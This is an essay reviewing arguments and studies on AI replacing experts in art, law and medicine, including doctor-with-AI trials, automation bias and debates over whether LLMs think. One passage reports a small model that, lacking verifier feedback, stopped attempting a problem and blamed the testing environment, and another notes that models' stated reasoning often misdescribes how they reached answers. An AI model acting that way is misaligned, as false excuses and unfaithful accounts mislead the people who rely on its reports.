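Elizabeth Anderson argues that a judgement that one good is worth more than another has no truth value if making it serves no practical purpose. She calls the project of ranking all works of art "foolish, boring, and stultifying". She also thinks that some goods play such different parts in our deliberations that comparing them is incoherent. A person who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship thinks about what she owes to each, rather than calculating their worth. Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such goods, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing a property. Professional work offers many cases where people have to do this. A family commissioning one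 portrait does not need to compare its worth with that of other goods, but a hospital with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend its next £100,000 on software or a nurse.

The conclusion does not depend on incommensurability. James Griffin points out that a loss can remain even when one option is clearly better. Someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one scoop of chocolate still goes without chocolate, and the extra vanilla does not replace it. Similarly, the woman could be right to take the AI portrait and £50,000, and her father would still never have sat for a painter. This is the soundest form of the argument, but it shows only that something is lost, not that the exchange was bad.

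### Choosing, replacing and making new crafts

A woman who pays £600 for a portrait shows only that she would rather have it than the money. A critic could argue that she must be using a common scale, as must everyone who agrees on prices for such goods every day. But she may have no idea how much more she would have paid, and the test with the £10 suggests that there may be no exact answer. She also doesn't need a scale to choose sensibly. On a view that the economist Amartya Sen defends, a choice is justified as long as nothing else on offer is better, so if neither the portrait nor the money is better, she may reasonably choose either.

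This freedom can leave her worse off. Suppose she has the AI portrait and £510, and exchanges both for the painting, which is no worse. A month later she exchanges the painting for the AI portrait and £500, which is again no worse. Two reasonable decisions have left her £10 poorer with the same picture. Broome answers that this is puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at the same time. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so give herself a reason to stay with it. A family can do that with a painter, but a publisher that reviews its suppliers every year may find it harder.

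The argument doesn't prevent anyone from replacing the painter, and may even make replacement easier. If reason permits either option, a manager who has to explain the decision to a board can point to £500 in the accounts, but the goods of painting don't appear there. Buyers may also choose cheaper work that is worse if they can't tell the difference. The argument concerns what people lose, so it can't be used to predict what they will do. The loss would be just as real if the Susskinds were right about the future of every profession.

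People still play chess against each other long after Deep Blue's victory, for the same reasons as MacIntyre's seven-year-old. But most chess players don't need anyone to pay them, so the survival of chess doesn't show that other practices would survive too. MacIntyre observes that practices cannot last long without institutions, such as clubs, universities and hospitals, and that institutions have to concern themselves with money. A substitute that offers none of the goods of painting can still shut people out of them by taking the commissions that support painters.

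Photography and recorded music are the usual counterexamples. Cameras took over much of the portrait trade, and photography then became an art with its own masters. Recording created the role of record producer. Pye's definition allows any apparatus, so it can include both, and Luminous Landscape (2026), a photography site, applies his ideas to photographs. The site also reports a revival of interest in handmade goods among makers and collectors. According to Klein's *There is Much More in Workmanship than Not Spoiling the Job*, Pye expected handmade things to survive because people would still want individuality in what they own.

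These examples show that a new machine can bring new goods, which is a fair objection to counting only the losses, but they do not show that the old goods came back. A miniature painter who lost her sitters to a photographer's studio could have learned photography and enjoyed it, but that would not have restored the pleasures of painting their portraits.

Photography became a craft partly because the photographer still controlled so much, including the light, the moment and the print. An artist who works through two hundred AI images, rejects most of them and repaints part of the last one is exercising judgement and care in Pye's sense, while someone who accepts the first image is not. As the software improves, the first image will be good enough more often, which may leave less room for a new craft.

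### Survival and the clinician's satisfaction

The argument looks weakest when a patient's life is at stake. If an AI system saves a patient whom the doctor would have lost, the doctor's satisfaction in making a difficult diagnosis counts for nothing in comparison. Griffin uses the term "trumping" for cases where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another, and this seems to be one.

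A defender of craft should accept this because, on MacIntyre's account, anyone who enters a practice accepts the authority of its best standards so far and has to listen honestly to what others say about her inadequacies. A doctor who kept a task because she enjoyed it, knowing that a machine did it better, would be failing by the standards of medicine. Doctors do have another reason to keep their mastery, which is to notice when the AI is wrong. But that argument depends on comparing some patients' lives with others' on a common scale, and it would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever found medicine satisfying.

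### What the maker, the user and the culture lose

The maker loses the work itself and the understanding that comes from doing it. Pye put his hopes for the future of craft in amateurs, who can take as long as a piece needs because they don't depend on it for a living. But he said in the 1976 interview that an amateur never learns to work quickly, and so doesn't make enough mistakes to learn from. A painter without commissions can still paint as a hobby, but a surgeon can't operate as one, so the maker's loss would be most complete in medicine. Medicine is also where other people's interests most clearly outweigh that loss.

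Users may lose nothing when AI replaces a professional, as with a routine prescription renewal. They do lose something when the substitute is worse in a way they can't detect, or when they wanted a person to do the work, like a daughter who commissions a portrait of her father because she wants somebody to have spent twenty hours looking at him.

When fewer people practise a craft, a culture loses what they would have added for everyone else. MacIntyre says that external goods such as money usually belong to one person at another's expense, but that Turner enriched the whole community of painters when he transformed the painting of the sea. Pye's interest in furniture began with some eighteenth-century chairs made by an unknown man, probably from his village, and Pye went on to teach many students. A well-designed factory chair might have had the same effect on him, so the story doesn't prove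 that only handwork can do this. More worryingly, if MacIntyre is right that people learn to judge a practice by taking part in it or studying under those who do, a society with fewer painters will also have fewer people who can tell what it has lost.

Of the three fields, the argument is weakest in medicine, where a patient's recovery settles most disputes about who or what should do the work. Law falls between medicine and art. A client who wants to win a case is in much the same position as a patient, but courts develop the law partly from lawyers' arguments, and every later litigant can use a new argument that succeeds. If lawyers stopped inventing arguments and AI did not make up the difference, people who never hired a lawyer would be worse off.

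The argument is strongest in art. A painting has no separate result, like a cure or a verdict, that would show a machine had done the job better, and the fact that a particular person made it can be part of what the buyer wants. But the argument covers only some art, since someone buying a picture for a biscuit packet usually wants only the picture.

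## The case for experts working with AI, and whether they improve on AI alone

People who want experts to keep their roles can argue that AI extends expertise instead of removing it, even if they don't think mastery is invaluable. Autor thinks AI could let more people do expert work. Medical associations want doctors to stay in charge and use AI as support. Patients may take this to mean that a doctor with AI is safer than AI alone.

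### Letting more people make expert decisions

Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards to illustrate that expertise pays well when a job requires it and few people have it. Both jobs involve quick decisions that prevent deadly collisions, but controllers need years of training, while crossing guards usually need none. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250, nearly four times as much as the median crossing guard.

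Computers strengthened professionals, but Autor thinks AI could let workers with sound but shorter training make some of the decisions that only doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals make now, because it can help with the decision itself. He thinks this could improve jobs for people without degrees and lower the price of medical care and legal help. He presents this as something societies could achieve, not as a forecast.

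Autor's main example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do in the United States. A group of nurses and doctors invented the role in the 1960s because primary care doctors were scarce, and by 2022 about 224,000 people held it, nearly three times as many as in 2011. Autor credits mostly new training, certification and changes in the rules, and partly electronic records, which gave the nurses better information. AI had no part in this, so the example shows that people with less training than doctors can take over some of their decisions, but not that AI will make this happen more often.

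Autor's evidence about AI itself comes from less specialised work. In a 2023 experiment, professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks took 40 per cent less time, and the weakest writers who used it did about as well as the median writer who did not. In a study of customer service agents, novices with AI suggestions performed as well after three months as novices without them did after ten.

He doesn't think AI can turn just anyone into an expert. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house with the help of a YouTube video, though he has never touched a pair of electrical pliers. If the box differs from the one in the video, he risks a shock or a fire, while an electrician who watched the same video would cope. So his plan depends on a supply of people with solid basic training, which AI may reduce if it does the work that juniors learn from. The letter in Issues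 in Science and Technology adds that employers promote young lawyers partly on the number of briefs they write, so one who takes time to understand the work may fall behind one who lets AI do it.

Autor's plan to spread expertise also needs a limit. If expertise pays because it is scarce, spreading it will lower the pay of the people who already have it. Autor accepts this for doctors, whose monopoly over medical care he wants to weaken. But he also thinks the main danger of AI for workers is that expertise will become worthless because everybody has it. A nurse practitioner who uses AI avoids that future only if her part of the job still takes skill.

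### The medical associations' position

The AMA regularly calls AI "augmented intelligence", to stress that it assists doctors. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, argues that AI "should not replace physician decision-making" and should be limited to a supporting role. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* cites both positions and rejects them.

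These associations represent doctors, who would lose most from replacement, and Autor recalls that the AMA also fought the rules that allowed nurse practitioners to work. Their self-interest doesn't make them wrong. There could be good reasons to keep a doctor in charge even if she added nothing to accuracy, such as having someone to answer for the decision. But experiments can test the claim that patients get better decisions when a doctor is in charge.

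### When checking lowers accuracy

Supervision can do the harm Emanuel describes even when AI is right much less than 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A doctor reviews every answer, corrects 30 of the 100 errors and overrules 45 right answers. Together they get 885 right, so her review has lowered accuracy from 90 per cent to 88.5.

The doctor in this example is fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones. She overrules 30 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and only 5 per cent of its right ones, so she is six times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. But the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so her review would help only if she were more than nine times as likely to overrule the wrong ones.

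In general, let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the expert corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Her review changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*, so it helps only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The same doctor would raise accuracy to 82 per cent if the AI were right 80 per cent of the time, but lower it to about 94 per cent if the AI were right 99 per cent of the time. As the AI improves, she can keep improving on it only by becoming more selective about when she overrules it, and its remaining errors may be harder to notice.

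### Experiments with people and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured how people did alone, how AI did alone and how they did together. Most used older kinds of AI than LLMs. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), which is a fairly large gain. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

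When the task was to choose between fixed options, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When the task was to create something, such as text or a picture, they did better by 0.19, though with only 34 results that gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person who is creating something can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to AI. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

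Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. In one pair of experiments in the collection, people sorted photographs of birds and picked out fake hotel reviews, with AI systems that were right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. People alone got 81 per cent of the birds right, and with AI they got 90. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and with AI only 69, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, doctors will find it harder to improve on AI's answers as it overtakes them.

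These results are old, but newer ones look much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use AI agents to find new studies of generative AI and extract their results. The October version covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, and the results vary widely between experiments. Still, almost none of the studies were in the earlier collection, so finding the same pattern again is good evidence for it.

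Comparing an expert working with AI against the better of the two alone is a demanding test, because a hospital may not know in advance whether the expert or the AI will do better on a new kind of case.

### Doctors with an LLM

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of doctors working with an LLM. Of 50 American doctors, 25 were chosen at random to use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

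Most of the doctors had little experience with LLMs, as 29 of the 50 had used one less than once a month or never. The researchers, however, had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 did better than those without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that they scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

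Other researchers have since tried to get more out of combining doctors with AI, some by training the doctors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which every doctor was trained in what LLMs can and can't do, and half then worked with GPT-4o.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on where the two differed. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the others saw it afterwards.

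*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. The researchers asked one group to diagnose difficult cases and then revise their answers after seeing a suggestion from GPT-5.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
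| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan (GPT-4o) | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In every row, the doctors did better with AI than without it, and AI alone had the highest score. The rows can't be compared directly with each other because the kidney trial counted a case as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's first three, while the other trials used graded scores.

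The Pakistani trial didn't test whether training solves the problem, because doctors in both groups had the training. The doctors without AI also scored far lower than the Americans in Goh's trial, which left more room for improvement. Everett's design came closest to closing the gap. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and the difference between assisted doctors and AI alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The AI's own score is less certain, because it is based on 30 answers and appears as 90 per cent in the paper's summary but 87 in its results.

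### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

Experts can fail to correct an AI's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82 per cent to 46. Real systems make far fewer errors, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in hospitals.

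An AI can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71 to 39 per cent on the cancers that the AI had missed. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that there was no cancer.

Training doctors to evaluate AI advice only partly protects them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's answers. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9 per cent, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent.

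Better warnings may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, and half the cases contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, along with a traffic-light rating of each answer's reliability based on the judgments of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors. Other LLMs therefore did part of the checking, and a hospital could use the same ratings to decide which answers a doctor needs to see at all.

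Experts also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis in 178 cases that the doctors had first got wrong, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a mistaken suggestion.

Agarwal and colleagues found both faults in 2023, when they gave radiologists an AI system that read chest X-rays. The AI was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, according to Autor, but using it did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists often overrode the AI when it was confident and followed it when it was unsure and their own view was better. Autor concludes that radiologists need training in how to use the tool. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a later talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who says the AI outperformed 78 per cent of 227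 radiologists. He proposes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and doctors should read the others, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure themselves.

Dividing the work this way fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although it doesn't prove the division caused the gain. But if no doctor looks at the cases where the AI is confident, the AI has replaced the doctor for those cases, so the most accurate way for experts to work with AI may involve a good deal of replacement.

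### Where an expert adds something

An expert can improve on AI when she knows something it doesn't. In the Pakistani trial, doctors with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone in 31 per cent of cases, though they did worse on average. LUMS, the research team's university, reports that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details the AI seemed to have missed. Doctors probably have more chances to notice such things in real consultations than in written cases, where someone has already chosen which facts to include.

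Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied consultations a little closer to a real visit. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM, and in some of them an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. The assistant had only the conversation to work from, so its advice depended on the doctor's questions. The study did not test AI alone, and at least one of its authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

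Two judges can also do better than one if they make different mistakes, as the people and the AI did with the birds. This works only if someone or something can tell which of them to believe in a given case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares AI systems that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The better the match, the more often a person working with the AI did better than either did alone.

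A formula can combine the AI's estimate with the doctor's judgement, an approach Meehl favoured, so the doctor doesn't have to decide whether to overrule the machine. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports that averaging an AI system's estimate with a senior doctor's stated confidence got 98.1 per cent of cases right, against 96.8 per cent for the senior doctors alone. Both the gain and the test were small.

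Finally, the expert needs an answer she can check and enough time to check it. Sánchez suggests that this is why assistance has worked best with images. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. In colonoscopy, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A doctor can judge a highlighted spot in seconds. But checking a diagnosis can take almost as much thought as making one, and a clinic that buys AI to see more patients may not give its doctors time to do it.

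Neither trial compared the doctors with AI alone, and that comparison makes little sense when the software can only detect a danger and a doctor has to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which software read heart tracings and warned the doctor when a patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of the patients in the warning group had died, against 4.3 per cent of the others.

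If Autor's nurse practitioner knows less than the AI, these experiments suggest that she will diagnose better with it than without it, but not as well as the AI would alone. A clinic that cared only about diagnosis might then ask why she should make the final decision. Autor's best answer is his example of putting in a catheter. The procedure follows set steps that a video or an AI system can explain, but sooner or later something unexpected happens, and then the patient needs someone in the room who knows what to do.

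## Whether current AI thinks, and whether replacement depends on it

In the trials that compared doctors to an LLM, the LLM working alone scored highest. People who want a professional anyway often answer that the machine doesn't really think. They may mean that it handles symbols without understanding them, that expertise is a skill of the whole body rather than a calculation, that AI can't judge because nothing is at stake for it, or that it repeats familiar patterns and fails on anything new. Some of these objections should worry a patient or client much more than others.

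### Symbols without meaning

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to researchers at Yale whose program could answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, a reader will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. The program could give the same answer, and some people took this to mean that it understood the story.

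Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with piles of Chinese writing and English rules for matching Chinese symbols with one another by their shapes alone. People outside pass in stories and questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he still understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

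One reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. That doesn't quite settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, it wouldn't follow that Cole couldn't understand English. So whoever carries out the steps may lack the understanding that the steps produce.

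In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related case against language models in particular. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on different islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and take the place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning from it.

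Anyone who took the octopus as a forecast would have expected LLMs to fail such requests, but they mostly don't. Current LLMs give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which people have written a great deal about. Searle made no such forecast. He assumed that the man in his room gives perfect answers, so no test of a machine's answers can count for or against his argument, and a patient would get the right diagnosis from the room. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that LLMs fatally undermine the Chinese room argument. But Searle thought his conclusion held whatever formal rules the computer followed, and a person with enough paper and time could do an LLM's arithmetic by hand.

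Experiments can still test whether a system uses the meaning of what it reads. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, an LLM that other researchers trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet its predictions often stay accurate when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it wasn't relying on what the instructions meant. This would be a fault in professional work. A system that had learned to match a law firm's usual contracts would look competent on those, but could fail when a client asked for something unusual.

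### Skill that lives in the body

From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that formal rules can't capture important parts of human mental life. He and his brother Stuart later described five stages of learning a skill, ending in expertise, and a sixth, mastery, for people who keep trying to improve.

Learning to drive illustrates the stages. A novice follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine. A competent driver who is late for a train makes a plan, ignores whatever doesn't affect it and worries about whether it will work. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide how to slow down. An expert eases off without having to decide. Rousse and Scapini quote the Dreyfuses as writing that, when things go normally, experts "don't solve problems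 and don't make decisions; they do what normally works". Masters experiment on purpose, and sometimes change how everyone else does the job.

The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that this understates the role of analysis. He argues that experts store patterns, recognise them quickly and use them to choose which possibilities to examine. If he is right, expertise looks much more like something a computer could do.

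Even if the Dreyfuses are right, their argument protects professionals less than it did when they made it, because it was aimed at rule-based programs like MYCIN. What they call intuition, a feel for the typical situation, comes from meeting many examples, as does an LLM's skill. The part of their argument that still holds concerns bodily skills. Rousse and Scapini, who defend the Dreyfus account, accept that AI currently puts less pressure on the bodily skills of craftspeople than on work done at a computer. This is more reassuring for surgeons and potters than for tax lawyers, though how long it remains so will depend on progress in robotics.

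### Calculation without judgment

In a 2019 book, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation that computers do so well, from judgment, a form of thinking that is "reliable, just, and committed". Someone who judges, in his sense, cares whether her view of things is accurate and holds herself answerable for it. A solicitor who wakes at night worried that she got a filing date wrong will get up and check because a client could lose his house, while an LLM that produced the wrong date has nothing to lose.

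The client needs the right date, and may not need a solicitor who worries about it. A second program that checked every date might catch the error more reliably than a worried solicitor would. People with a lot at stake can also judge badly. The Swiss dentists who recommended treatment to a patient who needed none had a stake in the answer because they stood to earn a fee.

Smith's argument is more convincing when the hard part is deciding what the question is. A woman who asks a lawyer to sue her brother may need someone to ask what she hopes to get out of it. Richardson and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI system with seven features of human problem-solving, and found that none decides for itself which problem is worth solving. A person sets the objective for every system. When a request is vague, coding agents mostly assume one reading without mentioning that they chose it.

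That is a serious weakness in an adviser, but it doesn't show that a system must care about anything to overcome it. Richardson and colleagues suggest rewarding AI systems for questioning how a problem is framed, which would be an ordinary use of graded feedback.

### Repeating patterns and meeting new problems

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task does not prove intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at almost anything. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. If LLMs only repeat patterns from their training, they should fail on unfamiliar problems. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported what looked like that failure.

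Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

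The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few disks, began to fail at seven or eight, and soon solved none. Giving them the method did not help. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves with ten disks, but it went wrong after about four moves in a puzzle about getting actors and their agents across a river. It failed even a version of that puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains fewer examples of the river puzzle, which would support the claim that the models repeat patterns.

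Lawsen (2025) soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen objected that the models had stopped early to avoid very long answers, and that some of the river puzzles had no solution. The Apple researchers had marked models as failing when they did not get six or more pairs across in a boat for three people, which is impossible. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves a 15-disk tower, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Nearly all of the programs worked, though there were few trials.

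In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and kept their conclusion. They pointed out that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake came at about the 40th of 255 moves, long before a model could run out of space. They also didn't accept programs as evidence of reasoning. They cited Searle's Chinese room argument and compared a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integrating by hand.

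Later experiments partly supported each side. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to avoid long answers, and it still failed at around eight disks. But it solved river crossings with as many as 100 pairs once the boat held four. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found that letting an LLM make one move at a time and see the result didn't delay the collapse.

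In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) then had LLMs solve a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, they made separate calls to a fairly small LLM until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. Suppose the LLM gets a move right with probability *p*, its attempts are independent and, as the worst case, all its wrong answers to a move are the same. Then requiring a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). If *p* is 0.99, an LLM with one try at each move will probably make a mistake within about a hundred moves. Requiring a lead of four votes gives it about a 99 per cent chance of getting every move right.

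The researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, so the experiment shows that LLMs can carry out a long plan, not that they can make one. It does suggest that the Apple team had mostly found slips in long mechanical work, which voting or a short program can remove. Such slips matter if a hospital wants an LLM to follow a 200-step protocol unaided, but they are weak evidence that the models couldn't reason, since few people could dictate 255 moves without a mistake either.

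Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI series, are a better guide because the solver has never seen the puzzles before. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out the rule behind each visual puzzle. The winner of the yearly ARC Prize contest scored 24 per cent in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91 per cent and that four teams passed 85 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover by exploring. People can solve all of them. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9 per cent with one that also preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with an adapted set-up and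 about 70 per cent with the standard one.

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and planned from them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that tests guesses about a game a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. The system scored about 76 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. This behaviour is hard to describe as repeating patterns, unless the habit of testing guesses counts as a pattern.

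AI has also proved theorems that nobody had proved before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network that cutting a single link would not split in two, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had worked on it since the 1970s without proving it, so the model had no proof to copy. Yet the same model did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games until OpenAI changed the settings so that it kept its earlier reasoning.

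Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He thinks the key question is how robust its new ability is, and he expects models to do best where someone can verify the answer. The models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work in November still showed weak research judgement, which suggests he is right. A proof checker can show immediately that a step fails, but nobody can check as quickly whether a report makes the right point or a divorce settlement was wise.

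Models' answers can also get worse over repeated attempts when nothing checks them. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) removed a standard algorithm from a model's knowledge and asked the model to invent it again. Without feedback from a verifier, its answers became shorter and vaguer each round, and in extreme cases it stopped attempting the problem or wrote that the testing environment was at fault. The example comes from a very small model, so stronger ones may take longer to decline.

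### What happens inside the model

A model's answers alone can't show whether it worked them out or recalled them, so researchers have begun to look inside the model. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified stand-in for the model in which they could see which concepts were active and how one affected another.

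The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The concept of Texas became active first, and then led to Austin. When they swapped Texas for California inside the model, it answered Sacramento, so it had evidently worked out the state on the way to the answer. They also gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, "rabbit" was already active as a possible ending, and the line it wrote led up to that word. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

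So this fairly small model took intermediate steps and planned ahead, at least in these cases. The team's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The results also bear on the Chinese room argument, because something inside the model plays part of the role that the idea of Texas plays for a person. Searle could reply that it is still a symbol connected to other symbols.

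A model's own account of its reasoning can be unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit, but when researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Richardson and colleagues report that written reasoning often fails to reflect how a model reached its answer, though it does contribute to the answer when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. A doctor who reads an LLM's explanation of an easy diagnosis may therefore learn little about how the model reached it.

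### What replacement needs

More testing can settle whether AI copes with new problems, and where someone can check the answers, tests have largely shown that it does. Testing can also show whether a skill needs a human body, for example by seeing whether a robot can set a broken wrist well. It can even show part of what Smith calls judgment. Richardson and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same problem, worded as if it had one answer but with too little information to reach one, and scoring whether they notice the gap.

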